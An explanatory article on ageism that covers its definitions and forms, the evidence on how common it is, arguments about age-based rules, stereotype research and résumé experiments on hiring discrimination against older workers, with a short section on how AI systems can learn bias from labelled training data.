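# Ageism and how AI systems can learn it from training data

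## What is ageism?

Ageism is stereotyping, prejudice or discrimination based on age. It can affect anyone, but most of the research concerns older people, usually those aged 65 and over, and "ageism" on its own generally means bias against them. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can learn ageism from records and texts produced by people who held ageist views or made ageist decisions.

The number of people at risk of ageism is rising. According to CNA's *As life expectancy rises, talks start on a UN treaty* (2026), the UN projects that the population over 65 will double in the next 50 years, to a fifth of humanity, and talks on a UN treaty to protect older people began in July 2026.

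Robert Butler, an American gerontologist who later became the first director of the US National Institute on Aging, coined the word "ageism" in 1969 as a parallel to racism and sexism. *Ageism* (2017), an article in *International Psychogeriatrics*, quotes his definition as "prejudice by one age group toward other age groups". This definition covers bias against the young as well as the old, but it mentions only prejudice. The World Health Organization's *Ageing* (2025) uses a broader definition that includes stereotypes (how people think), prejudice (how they feel) and discrimination (how they act), towards others or oneself.

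A stereotype is a belief about what members of a group are like, such as a shop assistant's assumption that a customer of 75 cannot use a smartphone. Prejudice is a feeling, and prejudice toward older people is often pity. Discrimination is conduct, such as when a manager leaves a 60-year-old off a training course, thinking it would be wasted at that age. Any of the three can occur without the others. Another manager might believe that older workers learn slowly and still send everyone on the course.

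Belief, feeling and behaviour are hard to separate in questionnaire data on ageism. In *The World Health Organization ageism towards older persons scale*, Ayalon, de Paula Couto and colleagues (2026) wrote separate statements for each component and put them to 1,778 adults in the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom. They expected the answers to form three clusters, but the clusters overlapped so heavily that the three-part statistical model failed, and a single scale of ten statements worked better. For example, people who said they felt bored listening to older adults also tended to say they avoided them. This is limited evidence that belief leads to action, because the "behaviour" items were people's own reports of small social habits such as listening and asking for opinions. They did not measure how employers with a low view of older workers treat applicants.

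### Forms of ageism

Some ageism is built into institutions through rules such as a compulsory retirement age or a hospital policy that rations treatment by age. People can apply these rules without disliking older people or even noticing that the rules disadvantage them. Researchers therefore often have to infer institutional ageism by comparing outcomes across age groups, as WHO's *Global report on ageism* explains.

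Interpersonal ageism happens between individuals. One much-studied example is "elderspeak", the simplified vocabulary and overly accommodating tone that some people use with anyone who looks old. Self-directed ageism occurs when people apply age stereotypes to themselves. For example, a 70-year-old woman who wants to take a university course might not enrol because she believes she is too old to learn. She may have absorbed that belief decades before it applied to her, since children know their culture's age stereotypes from about the age of four, according to WHO.

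Ageism can also be hostile or benevolent. Hostile ageism means resenting or excluding older people, for instance because they are seen as a burden or an obstacle. Benevolent ageism means treating them warmly or protectively while assuming they are less capable. Psychologists measure both with the 13-statement Ambivalent Ageism Scale. *Ageism and Behavior Change During a Health Pandemic* gives "Old people are a drain on the healthcare system and economy" as a sample hostile statement and "Older people need to be protected from the harsh realities of society" as a benevolent one. The second statement sounds kind but assumes that older people cannot cope.

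Benevolent and hostile ageism tend to occur in the same people. *Identifying and Addressing Implicit Ageism in the Co-Design of Services* reports that the scale's creators found a correlation of 0.62 between the two, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The paper's own study found a correlation of 0.65, though 40% of its participants leaned towards benevolent ageism and 23% towards hostile ageism.

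Benevolent ageism does not seem to be harmless, even when it is kindly meant. *Benevolent Ageism* (Sublett and Bisconti, 2019) studied 150 people aged 65 and over and found that benevolent ageism predicted depression even after accounting for hostile ageism. However, the participants had recruited one another, and the correlation does not show the direction of any effect, since people who are already depressed may attract more unwanted help. A companion study of 135 older people, *Expanding Benevolent Ageism* (Sublett and Bisconti, 2019), found distinct kinds of patronising treatment, including unwanted help, protection and condescending endearments.

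### How common is it?

WHO's best-known figure on ageism is that one person in two is ageist against older people. It comes from *Ageism, Healthy Life Expectancy and Population Ageing* (Officer, Thiyagarajan and colleagues, 2020), which used nine questions related to age from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. The data came from the 2010 to 2014 wave, which had 83,034 respondents in 57 countries. Four questions were about the respondent's own opinion, such as whether older people are a burden on society or have too much political influence. In the other five, respondents estimated what *most people in their country* think, for example whether most people regard those over 70 as competent or would accept a suitably qualified 70-year-old as their boss.

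The researchers then ran a latent class analysis, which sorts respondents into groups with similar patterns of answers. Three groups fitted the data best, and the researchers labelled them low, moderate and high in ageist attitudes. The low group held 44% of respondents, the moderate group 32% and the high group 24%. The "one in two" figure comes from combining the moderate and high groups, which make up 56% of respondents.

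The "one in two" figure is less certain than it sounds. Someone who likes older people but reports, perhaps accurately, that most compatriots look down on them will score as more ageist on several of the nine questions. Officer and colleagues also counted willingness to accept a 30-year-old boss as a sign of *low* ageism, which is an odd way to measure attitudes to older people. More than half of the people included in the figure were in the moderate group, and counting only the high group would give one in four. The survey had no questions about discrimination. The figure also averages over very large differences between countries, with 39% of respondents in the high group in low- and lower-middle-income countries against 8% in high-income ones.

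The data are also old. According to *Pension Tension*, a study of pensions and attitudes to age, the 2010–2014 wave was the only one to cover attitudes towards older adults, so the data can't show whether those attitudes have changed. Officer and colleagues wrote of one in two people "included in this study", whereas WHO now writes of half the world's population. The data support a narrower claim, that in the early 2010s about a quarter of the people surveyed gave a strongly negative pattern of answers and about a third gave a middling one.

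Younger people also experience ageism, and in Europe they report more of it than older people do. According to WHO, more than a third of people aged 65 and over in a 2008 and 2009 survey of 28 European countries said they had experienced ageism, and only those aged 15 to 24 reported a higher rate. Measures that help one group may not help the other. Bratt, Abrams and Swift (2020), in *Supporting the Old but Neglecting the Young?*, compared about 8,100 people aged 70 and over with about 11,600 aged 15 to 29 across 29 countries. In countries with stronger structural support for older people, older people suffered less age discrimination and younger people suffered more. Older people also suffered less age discrimination in countries with strong social norms against it, but younger people did not. Researchers have studied ageism against younger people far less, according to *Scoping Review on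 Ageism against Younger Populations*.

### Why age differs from race and sex

Unlike race and sex, which most people keep for life, age changes constantly. A 30-year-old who discriminates against older people is helping to sustain a practice that will apply to them too if they live long enough. Age is also continuous, so there is no natural point at which a worker becomes an "older worker", and laws and studies draw the line at different ages. US employment law protects workers from 40, while many health statistics put everyone from 60 or 65 up in a single group. A researcher's choice of cutoff can change the findings.

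People also accept many differences in treatment by age that they would reject by race. For example, full pensions may start at 65 and voting at 18, and some countries restrict driving after 70 (Gosseries, *Are early-age limits morally worse than late-age ones?*). Doctors invite people to cancer screening at the ages when the risk justifies it. Choice does not explain why people accept these differences. The philosopher Axel Gosseries (2014) stresses in *What Makes Age Discrimination Special?* that nobody chooses their age, so the fact that age changes cannot by itself excuse unequal treatment.

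One defence of age rules is that age is a proxy for something harder to observe, such as maturity or physical strength. Gosseries thinks age is a fairly reliable proxy for the very young and the very old, but a poor one for people in between. Between a 35-year-old and a 45-year-old, other factors often matter more, and the differences within each age group can exceed the difference between the groups. Courts have accepted the proxy argument while disputing particular age limits. In a 2011 case about pilots, the European Court of Justice accepted that physical abilities decline with age but questioned a limit of 60 where 65 was the alternative.

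This defence is weaker when the prediction is accurate only because of an injustice. In a society that keeps girls out of school, for example, sex will predict skills very well. Gosseries suggests that the same may hold for age. If employers stop training people at 50, age will predict out-of-date skills at 60.

Another defence of treating people differently by age is that justice concerns how people fare over their entire lives, so an inequality at one moment matters mainly if it adds to inequality over a lifetime. A minimum voting age treats a 17-year-old and a 40-year-old differently today, but the 40-year-old had no vote at 17 either, and the 17-year-old will eventually be 40. On this argument, the rule is excusable because it leaves neither worse off over a complete life, whereas a rule that denied women the vote would disadvantage them permanently.

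Gosseries calls this the defensive use of the idea and distinguishes it from a bolder, affirmative use, which is to argue that some age rules actively make lives more equal. For example, a 70-year-old has usually had decades of paid work, so compulsory retirement that frees a job for a 25-year-old may narrow the gap between their lifetimes.

He makes two replies to the defensive version. First, any restriction on people's freedom needs a reason, and showing that a rule creates no lifetime inequality does not provide one. A ban on travelling abroad in the year one turns 50 would be pointless, even though it would fall equally on everybody who reached that age. Second, many age rules are not neutral over whole lives. If a benefit starts at 45, people who die at 44 never get it. One can add that a rule is neutral only if it stays in force for a lifetime. A worker who is 60 when employers adopt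 a new practice that favours the young is disadvantaged by it, but never benefited from it at 30.

The affirmative version depends on facts about the person. For example, a 62-year-old woman who spent twenty years raising children has not had forty years of employment, even though her age might suggest it. Gosseries (2023) later concluded in *Age Limits and the Significance of Entire Lives Egalitarianism* that whole-life equality may be central to only a limited number of justified age limits.

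Another objection is that lifetime totals are the wrong thing to count. *Is age discrimination a less serious form of discrimination?* argues that treating people differently by age can also create a hierarchy of social status and convey that some people are worth less. Being looked down on at 70 is just as degrading even if everyone else can expect the same when they reach that age. The whole-life argument seems strongest for a public, stable rule with a purpose of its own, such as a voting age, and does very little to justify an employer quietly discarding applications from people over 55.

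### How an AI system learns from examples

Most current AI systems rely on a model, a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers set these numbers through training rather than choosing each one by hand. Suppose a company wants software that ranks job applicants. Its engineers collect old applications and give each one a label, "hired" or "not hired", which the model should learn to predict. The applications and their labels are the training data. The numbers start out arbitrary, so the model's first predictions are worthless. The training procedure compares each prediction with the label, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times across the examples. The company can then run the model on new applicants. The labels record whom the employer hired, which may not match who would have done the job well, and nothing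 in the training procedure corrects for the difference.

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from large amounts of text by predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, from the words before it. The right answer is whatever comes next in the text, so nobody has to write labels by hand. Developers usually then train the model further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its replies.

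An audit is a planned test of a dataset or system for differences between groups. An auditor might count how many faces in a photograph collection belong to people over 65, or submit the same job application twice, changing only the date of birth, and compare the scores. As with institutional ageism, the evidence is in the results, so the auditor does not have to establish what anyone intended.

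## What do people believe about older people, and is it true?

People usually think well of older people's intentions and less well of their abilities, but studies of actual workers support few of the specific complaints about older ones. Employers' beliefs about older applicants partly determine whom they hire, and those hiring decisions may later become the labels used to train an AI system.

### Warm but less competent

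The stereotype content model, which the psychologists Fiske and Cuddy developed with colleagues, describes stereotypes of social groups on two dimensions, warmth and competence. Warmth concerns a group's intentions, such as whether its members seem friendly and sincere. Competence concerns whether they seem able to act on those intentions. According to the model, people infer both from a group's position in society. They see high-status groups as competent and groups that compete with them for jobs or money as cold. Each combination goes with a typical feeling. Groups that seem competent but cold, such as the rich, attract envy, while groups that seem warm but incompetent attract pity.

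People usually pity older people. *This Old Stereotype* (Cuddy, Norton and Fiske, 2005) describes surveys in which Americans rated 24 groups on five-point scales. "Elderly people" scored 3.78 for warmth, above the average of 3.18 for all groups, but 2.63 for competence, below the average of 3.10. They attracted more pity than 79% of the other groups, some admiration, and almost no contempt or envy.

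Students in Belgium, Costa Rica, Hong Kong, Israel, Japan and South Korea gave older people similar ratings, averaging 3.49 for warmth and 2.53 for competence. The averages for the three East Asian samples were almost the same, which suggests that a tradition of respect for elders does not prevent the stereotype. However, the raters were all students, and managers may think differently. The stereotype also depends on which older person people imagine. *What do we really know about age-related stereotypes and well-being* (2024) points out that a "grandmother" and an "elder statesman" bring different traits to mind.

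The model also predicts how people behave. In preliminary data from a representative US sample, groups that seemed warmer received more help and groups that seemed less competent faced more exclusion, so older people can expect both. A neighbour may offer to carry their shopping, for instance. As an example of exclusion, Cuddy and colleagues cite an analysis of taped consultations in which doctors gave patients over 65 less detailed medical information than younger patients.

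Some of the help people offer older adults is unwanted. Vale, Bisconti and Sublett (2020), in *The Modifiability of the Stereotype Content Model*, gave 717 younger adults a story about someone offering a grocery shopper unnecessary help. The participants thought the offer was more necessary and more appropriate when the shopper was old, which is an example of benevolent ageism.

Being competent may not be enough for an older person to overturn the stereotype. Cuddy and colleagues had 55 Princeton students read about George, a 71-year-old retired plumber. In one version, George loses his keys and his wife has to remind him where they are. In another, he is proud of his memory and eventually finds them himself. A third version leaves out the keys. The students rated the forgetful George warmest, at 7.47 out of 9, compared with 6.85 for the George with the good memory and 6.59 for the third.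 They rated all three about equally competent, and the researchers concluded that the belief that older people are incompetent resists change.

This experiment is weak evidence, partly because even the George meant to seem competent spends half an hour looking for his keys. The reported test statistics also do not match the reported means and standard deviations. Recalculating the comparison between the first two Georges gives a t value of about 1.8 instead of 5.03, and 1.8 is too small to be statistically significant in a sample of this size. Vale and colleagues found that competence ratings did change when the older shopper turned down the help.

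The model is now a standard tool for studying stereotypes, and *An exploratory semantic analysis of age-related stereotypes in OpenAI’s GPT 4o model* (2025) applies it to a language model.

### How people think older people should behave

People also have beliefs about how older people *ought* to behave, which psychologists call prescriptive stereotypes. North and Fiske (2013), in *Act Your (Old) Age*, identified three:

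- **Succession:** older people should give up well-paid jobs and prominent positions to younger people.
- **Consumption:** older people should not use too much of what everyone shares, such as health care.
- **Identity:** older people should not try to act young.

The researchers later built a questionnaire to measure these expectations. Psychology Today's *Are You Letting Ageism Affect the Way You Judge People?* (2019) gives "Older people shouldn't even try to act cool" as a sample statement about identity.

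North and Fiske ran six studies using written scenarios and simulated interactions. Younger participants felt more resentment than middle-aged and older participants did toward older people who broke these rules. They also rewarded older people who kept to the rules. In both cases, they reacted less strongly to younger or middle-aged people who behaved the same way.

The stereotype content model may explain how one person can attract both pity and resentment. In the model, older people seem warm partly because they do not seem to compete with anyone. A 63-year-old who applies for a promotion is competing, and so may face hostile ageism, while a retired neighbour of the same age would face benevolent ageism. If that is right, ratings of "elderly people" in general will understate the hostility that older job applicants face.

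Some expectations of older people conflict. *Age Specificity in Explicit and Implicit Endorsement of Prescriptive Age Stereotypes* (2022) found that people also expect them to stay active, partly to limit the strain on social security systems. A 67-year-old who stays in a senior job meets that expectation but violates the one that older people should make way for younger people.

### Are the workplace stereotypes accurate?

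People tend to rate older workers lower than younger ones. *Examining positive and negative perceptions of older workers* (2011), a meta-analysis that pools the results of earlier studies, found a correlation of −0.30 between age and ratings of whether to select someone for a job, and −0.21 for ratings of whether to advance them. The effect on selection was larger in studies where each participant rated both older and younger candidates. But occupational psychologists, in a statement to the United Nations, list reliability, experience and commitment among the common positive stereotypes of older workers.

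The largest test of the negative beliefs is Ng and Feldman's *Evaluating six common stereotypes about older workers with meta-analytical data* (2012). It covers the beliefs that older workers are less motivated, less willing to train and develop their careers, more resistant to change, less trusting, less healthy, and more prone to conflict between work and family. Ng and Feldman pooled 418 studies of people in real jobs, with 208,204 participants in total, and examined how age related to 39 variables relevant to these beliefs. They controlled for how long each person had worked for their employer, so that effects of long service would not be mistaken for effects of age.

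The evidence supported only one of the six stereotypes, that older workers are, on average, less willing to take part in training and career development. They may even be more motivated than younger workers. David Burkus' *Do Older Workers Have Bad Work Attitudes?* reports that an earlier meta-analysis found slightly more favourable job attitudes among older workers, including motivation.

The result on health is surprising, since chronic illness becomes more common with age. The likely explanation is that the studies included only people who were still working, and people whose health fails often leave their jobs. The result therefore applies to older workers, not to older people in general. The comparison is still useful to employers, who are mostly interested in people fit enough to apply. But the same process could also make older workers look more motivated, if the least motivated retire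 early.

The claim that "older workers are hard to train" confuses being less willing to train with being less able to learn. strategy+business' *Stereotypes and the Older Worker* gives several possible reasons for older workers' lower willingness to train. Memory for new facts declines with age, which can make classroom teaching unappealing. Older workers may expect less benefit from a course. Employers also tend to design training for younger staff. Missing out on training can reinforce the stereotype, as Fasbender (2017) points out in *Stereotype prejudice and discrimination towards older workers*.

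### What changes with age, and what an average can tell an employer

On average, older adults process new information more slowly and recall it less well than younger adults, but vocabulary and accumulated knowledge decline much later. Most jobs use both kinds of ability, so slower recall doesn't necessarily mean worse work. Cuddy and colleagues cite a review of studies in which older employees were as competent as younger ones, and sometimes more so.

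People expect ability to fade fairly late in life. In a study that Cuddy and colleagues describe, participants expected traits such as intelligence and productivity to start disappearing at about 72, and traits such as kindness at about 81. An employer who doubts the competence of a 55-year-old does so about 17 years before the decline these participants expected.

Even a real difference between age groups is weak evidence about any one applicant. Suppose that willingness to train had a correlation of −0.1 with age, in a workforce where ages had a standard deviation of ten years. Age would then account for 1% of the variation in willingness (the square of the correlation), and the average 60-year-old would be about a quarter of a standard deviation less willing than the average 35-year-old. If willingness follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen 60-year-old would still be more willing than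 a randomly chosen 35-year-old about 43% of the time. The application is usually better evidence, for example if it lists a course the applicant finished last year.

Averages are even less informative when age groups are broad. According to Princeton University's *Researchers chart new path for study of ageism*, North and Fiske argue against grouping everyone over 50 or 55 together. They would separate the "young-old", who are mostly working and in fairly good health, from the "old-old", who mostly are not.

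### Can stereotypes make people age worse?

The psychologist Becca Levy argues that age stereotypes can damage the health of the people they describe. *Subjective aging and psychological well-being in older adults* (2026) sets out the four parts of her stereotype embodiment theory. First, people absorb age stereotypes throughout their lives, starting long before they are old. Second, the stereotypes can affect people without their awareness. Third, the stereotypes matter more once they apply to the person who holds them. Fourth, the stereotypes affect health through psychological, behavioural and physiological pathways.

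For example, a boy might grow up hearing that old people are frail. At 68, he blames the pain in his knee on old age. He expects it to get worse (the psychological pathway), so he gives up walking and does not see a doctor (the behavioural one). Worrying about his decline also stresses his body (the physiological one). His knee gets worse, which seems to confirm what he believed.

Several long-term studies fit the theory. *Impact of self‐perception of aging on mortality of older patients in oncology* summarises a 38-year study of 385 people in which those with more negative views of ageing had a 30.2% greater decline in memory performance. In another study, also with a 38-year follow-up, 25% of people with negative age stereotypes had a cardiovascular event such as a stroke, compared with 13% of those with positive ones. *A cohort study of self-perception of ageing and all-cause mortality*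 (2024), which used a large, nationally representative sample of older people in China, found a lower risk of death among those who viewed their own ageing more positively.

The main difficulty is that poor health can also cause negative views of ageing. Someone with early heart disease has good reason to expect a difficult old age, and may die sooner because of the disease. Depression raises the same problem. *Longitudinal associations and mechanisms linking frailty, depression, and self-perceptions of aging* (2026) cites work by Joshanloo in which depressive symptoms predicted people's views of their own ageing more strongly than the reverse. A 38-year follow-up makes it less likely that existing illness fully explains the link between beliefs and health, but income, education and personality could still influence both.

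Comparisons between cultures are even harder to interpret. Levy and Ellen Langer compared people in China, deaf Americans and hearing Americans, reasoning that the first two groups had been less exposed to negative stereotypes in American media. *Societal Age Stereotypes in the U.S. and U.K* recounts that the Chinese participants had the most positive attitudes to ageing and the best memory scores, and the hearing Americans came last on both. But these groups differ in many other ways, including language and schooling.

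Experiments deal better with confounding because the researcher decides who sees which stereotype. In priming experiments, researchers flash words related to a stereotype too briefly for participants to notice. Negative age stereotypes worsened older adults' memory performance, slowed their walking and increased their cardiovascular response to stress. But these effects are short-lived, and other laboratories have failed to reproduce some well-known priming results. The experiments make the proposed pathways more plausible, but they do not show that decades of exposure cause heart disease or early death. The evidence supports an association between views of ageing and later health, but how much of it is causal remains uncertain. Any estimates of ageism's financial cost that rely on this association are therefore uncertain too.

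### Are attitudes changing?

American writing about older people has become slightly more negative over the past two centuries. In *Increasing Negativity of Age Stereotypes across 200 Years*, Ng, Allore and colleagues (2015) used a collection of 400 million words of American English printed between 1810 and 2009. For each decade, they found the words that appeared most often within four words of each of 11 terms for older people, such as "elderly" and "senior citizen". They kept only words that referred to an old person and were strongly associated with the term, which left 13,100 entries. Raters scored these from 1 (very positive) to 5 (very negative).

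On a five-point scale where 3 is neutral and higher scores are more negative, the trend line started at 2.93 in 1810. It rose by 0.012 points a decade and passed neutral around 1880. The total increase was 8.2%, or about a quarter of a point. Negativity rose along with the share of the population over 65 and the share of words about health and illness. Neither correlation is strong evidence of a cause, since any two things that rise steadily over 200 years will be correlated.

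Ng and Chow (2020), in *Aging Narratives Over 210 Years (1810–2019)*, extended the collection to 600 million words and again found a shift towards negativity. The regression slope they report, 0.0068 points per decade, implies a change of about 0.14 points over the entire period. Their paper gives the change as 0.142 points per decade, but at that rate the average would have passed the end of the scale by 2019.

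They also found that the words near terms for older people in newspapers mostly concerned marriage, family and the courts in the 1800s, but welfare, pensions and medical care in the 1900s. Magazines and non-fiction books moved towards illness and death, while fiction did not become notably more negative. Some of this change probably reflects new institutions more than new attitudes, since in 1850 there was no federal health programme for the elderly for newspapers to report on.

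By contrast, surveys over the past two decades show a fall in explicit bias, the preference people report when asked. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) analysed about 1.2 million US responses on age, which volunteers gave on the Project Implicit website between 2007 and 2024. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 3 a strong preference for young people, explicit bias fell from 0.53 to 0.36, about a third.

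The researchers measured implicit bias with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort faces and words. Someone who is faster when "young" shares a key with "good" and "old" with "bad" gets a positive score. The average score was 0.44 in both 2007 and 2024. Both kinds of bias have risen slightly since 2021, by 3% to 4%. Other countries show a similar split. *Study finds global downturn in bias against stigmatized groups* (Yates, 2025) describes a study of 1.4 million people in 33 countries, in which self-reported age bias fell between 2009 and 2019 while implicit age bias stayed the same.

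People may have become less willing to admit to age bias without changing their underlying associations. Self-reports and the implicit test seem to measure different things, since their correlation in the US data was only 0.12. The samples are not representative. The average US respondent to the age test was under 30 and 69% were women, although the researchers weighted the data to keep the mix of respondents constant over time. Psychologists dispute how much the implicit test reveals about any one person, so it is better suited to tracking averages.

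When asked directly in 2024, the youngest respondents reported a clear preference for young people (0.63), while respondents in their forties and above reported a very slight preference for old people (−0.07). On the implicit test, the two groups scored almost the same (0.45 and 0.46). This fits Levy's claim that people absorb age stereotypes early and carry them into old age.

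## How much discrimination do older workers face?

In experiments where researchers send employers matched fictitious applications, older applicants get about a third fewer positive replies than younger ones. The largest US experiment found strong evidence of discrimination against older women and much weaker evidence of discrimination against older men. Researchers know less about discrimination in dismissal, promotion and training, where such experiments are hard to run.

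### Why employment gaps do not prove discrimination

Older people who lose their jobs usually take longer to find new ones. *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?* (Neumark, Burn and Button, 2015) cites official US figures for 2014 in which unemployed people aged 55 to 64 had been out of work about 1.5 times as long as those aged 25 to 34, and people aged 65 and over about 1.6 times as long. Employers who avoid older applicants could cause this gap, but it has other possible causes. A 63-year-old may consider only jobs without heavy lifting, or may turn down a low wage because retirement is an acceptable alternative.

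Discrimination can also exist without a gap in employment rates. If employers reject older applicants more often, some of those applicants will apply for more jobs or settle for lower pay, and their employment rate may still look normal.

Economists long tried to measure discrimination by comparing the wages of workers with similar education and experience and attributing any remaining difference to discrimination. Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert (2021), in *The State of Hiring Discrimination*, point out that the data usually omit factors such as motivation and professional contacts, which may explain the remaining difference instead.

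### How a correspondence study isolates age

A correspondence study avoids these problems by using invented job seekers. Researchers write applications that match except for one trait, which they assign at random. They send the applications to employers with real vacancies and compare callback rates (the share of applications that get a positive reply). Because the applicants are invented, real differences in health, savings or willingness to apply can't affect the results. A difference in callbacks must therefore come from how employers react to the trait, or to something they infer from it. Auditors test hiring software in much the same way.

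Researchers used to send actors to interviews instead of sending written applications, which showed who got the job. But two actors never behave exactly alike, and interviews take far more time and money. Written applications cover only the first stage of hiring, though most of the discrimination seems to happen there. In an age study with actors that Neumark and colleagues cite, about three-quarters of the difference in treatment arose before the interview.

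Age is harder to isolate than race in résumé experiments. A researcher studying race can change the name on a résumé and leave everything else alone. Making an applicant 35 years older also means deciding what that person did in those years.

### The largest US experiment

In a 2019 study in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Neumark and colleagues sent 40,223 applications in response to 13,371 job advertisements in 12 US cities. It was by far the largest such experiment on age at the time. Each employer received three applications, one from someone aged 29 to 31 and two from people aged 49 to 51 or 64 to 66. The applications indicated age by the year of high school graduation. This was realistic, since 56% of the real résumés the researchers downloaded from a large job site included that year. They also chose first names common in each applicant's birth cohort.

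The applicants for administrative jobs were all women, those for security guard and janitor jobs were all men, and both sexes applied for retail sales jobs. Employers in these low-skilled occupations hire a relatively large number of older people, so the experiment may have missed the occupations where discrimination is worst. The callback rates were as follows:

| Job | Aged 29–31 | Aged 49–51 | Aged 64–66 |
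|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 18.7% | 15.4% | 12.2% |
| Administrative (women) | 14.4% | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Sales (women) | 28.7% | 25.9% | 18.4% |
| Sales (men) | 20.9% | 21.1% | 14.7% |
| Security guard (men) | 24.3% | 21.6% | 21.7% |
| Janitor (men) | 32.1% | 33.5% | 25.9% |

The middle group received 18% fewer callbacks than the youngest group, and the oldest received 35% fewer. The oldest applicants needed about eight applications for each callback, and the youngest needed about five. In administrative jobs, the oldest women received just over half as many callbacks as the youngest women.

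Women made up 72% of the applicants, mainly because there were so many administrative vacancies, so the overall figures reflect women's results more than men's. The results for men are less consistent. In sales and janitor jobs, men of about 50 did as well as men of about 30. For security guards, the gap between the oldest and youngest applicants was small enough to be due to chance.

Only the sales jobs allow a direct comparison of the sexes. In those jobs, the callback rate was 36% lower for the oldest women than for the youngest women, and 30% lower for the oldest men than for the youngest men. This difference between the sexes is modest, so the conclusion that older women fare much worse than older men depends partly on comparing different occupations, and partly on a statistical correction for qualities that employers care about but résumés do not show.

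The researchers also estimated what the callback gap would mean for unemployment. If job offers fall in proportion to callbacks and nothing else changes, a 35% lower callback rate makes a job search about 54% longer (1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54). That is close to the official figures for 2014. But the match does not show that discrimination explains the whole unemployment gap, because real job seekers change how they search, and the official figures cover every occupation.

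### Giving older applicants a realistic work history

Many earlier studies gave older and younger applicants the same amount of experience, so that they would differ only in age. But a 65-year-old who lists ten years of work looks unusual. An employer might reject that applicant because of the missing decades, and the researchers would count the rejection as age discrimination.

Neumark and colleagues analysed more than 25,000 real résumés and found that the experience people listed rose steadily with age, so they gave most of their older applicants a work history that began when they left school. The remaining older applicants got the traditional short history, which let the researchers compare the two designs. Some of the full histories also included a "bridge job", less demanding work that many people take before they retire.

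Overall, the length of the work history made almost no difference to how far the oldest applicants' callback rate fell below the youngest applicants'. The gap was 6.2 percentage points with a short history and 5.8 points with a full one, so the short histories in earlier studies probably had not misled researchers much.

Janitor jobs were the exception. Older applicants with a short work history were 9.4 percentage points less likely than young ones to get a callback, but with a full history the gap was only 1.7 points, which could easily be chance. So some of the apparent age discrimination against older janitors was probably a reaction to their short work histories.

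### The Heckman critique

The economist James Heckman identified a subtler problem with these experiments. Employers care about qualities that a résumé cannot show, such as reliability. Even if two groups have the same average level of these qualities, callback rates can differ simply because one group varies more than the other. Older applicants probably vary more, because they have had decades longer to build skills or let them lapse.

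Suppose an employer calls back applicants whose overall quality, including the hidden part, seems to clear a certain bar. The probability of a callback is then:

Φ((q − c + d) / σ)

Here q is the quality visible on the résumé, c is the bar, and d is the employer's adjustment for age, which is zero without discrimination and negative with it. The spread of the hidden qualities is σ, and Φ turns the result into a probability, assuming the hidden qualities follow a bell curve.

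Suppose all applicants have a weak résumé, with q − c = −1. If σ is 1 for younger applicants, 16% of them get a callback. If σ is 1.25 for older applicants and the employer does not discriminate, 21% of them do, because a more varied group contains more people whose hidden strengths make up for a weak résumé. If the employer does discriminate, with d = −0.25, the older applicants' rate falls to 16%. The experiment does not detect the discrimination because both groups then have the same callback rate.

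Strong résumés produce the opposite error, making an employer who does not discriminate appear to discriminate against older applicants. If q − c = 1, such an employer calls back 84% of younger applicants but only 79% of older ones.

The correction Neumark and colleagues used works because a larger σ shrinks the effect of everything on the résumé. If older applicants' hidden qualities vary more, a college degree should improve their chances less than it improves younger applicants' chances. The researchers therefore added skills picked at random to half of the sets of résumés, from a list that included a degree, fluent Spanish and an "employee of the month" award. They then estimated σ for each age group from how strongly these skills affected callbacks.

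The evidence of discrimination against older women remained after the correction. In sales jobs, the estimated penalty for the oldest women grew from 9.3 to 16.1 percentage points. In administrative jobs, it shrank from 6.7 to 5.4 points and became only marginally significant. But when the researchers excluded advertisements that appeared to be spam, the corrected estimate for administrative jobs was 8.1 points and clearly significant.

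For men, the correction left little clear evidence of discrimination:

- **Sales:** the penalty almost disappeared, falling from 4.4 to 0.5 points.
- **Security guard:** it rose from 2.8 to 5.8 points, which was marginally significant.
- **Janitor:** it rose from 6.2 to 15.3 points, but it fell by half and was no longer significant when the researchers used only full work histories.

These results do not rule out discrimination against older men. The corrected estimate for men in sales has a margin of error of nearly 8 points in either direction, so the true penalty could be zero or larger than the original estimate.

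The correction assumes that employers value at least one of the added skills equally in older and younger applicants, which the researchers could not fully test. Employers may, for example, value a degree from the 1970s less than a recent one. The added skills also had little effect on callbacks for sales jobs, so the corrected estimates for those jobs are uncertain for both sexes, including the very large penalty for women. The evidence is strongest for administrative jobs, because the gap there was large before any correction. A separate US experiment that Neumark and colleagues cite also found that women aged 55 to 58 got fewer callbacks for administrative jobs than women aged 35 to 42.

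If employers do treat older women worse than older men, appearance may be one reason. The researchers cite evidence that appearance matters more for women and that people think age damages women's looks more than men's, but their experiment did not test this explanation.

### Results from other countries

Lippens and colleagues pooled 306 correspondence experiments from 169 studies that first appeared between 2005 and 2020, with more than 900,000 fictitious applications. The experiments covered ten grounds of discrimination, including age, ethnicity and disability. The researchers divided the callback rate of each group facing possible discrimination by that of its comparison group. A ratio of 0.75, for example, means a 25% lower callback rate.

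The 2023 version of the meta-analysis found that older applicants were on average 34% less likely than younger ones to get a positive reply. The gap was almost the same for the oldest applicants in the US experiment by Neumark and colleagues, at 35%. Discrimination seemed worse in Europe, where older applicants received about half as many positive replies as younger ones. The 2021 version found no clear evidence that age discrimination in hiring had changed in recent years.

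Lippens and colleagues also found that the penalty for older applicants was at least as severe as the penalty for applicants from visible ethnic minorities. *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups*, an overview of the same kind of experiment, puts the penalty for older age above the one for race and ethnicity. These rankings depend heavily on which groups the averages include. The overview's average penalty for race and ethnicity is lower because it includes Hispanic applicants, who faced almost no penalty, mostly in US experiments, and applicants from Northern and Western Europe, who received about 19% fewer callbacks.

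The average for age has a similar problem, because "older" means different things in different experiments. In the US experiment, the penalty at about 65 was twice the penalty at about 50. The gap between Europe and the United States could also partly reflect the ages and jobs that researchers chose. Lippens and colleagues do not try to explain the gap.

### How job advertisements put older people off

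The wording of a job advertisement can discourage older people from applying. A phrase such as "digital native" suggests that the employer wants someone who grew up with the internet, even though it does not mention age.

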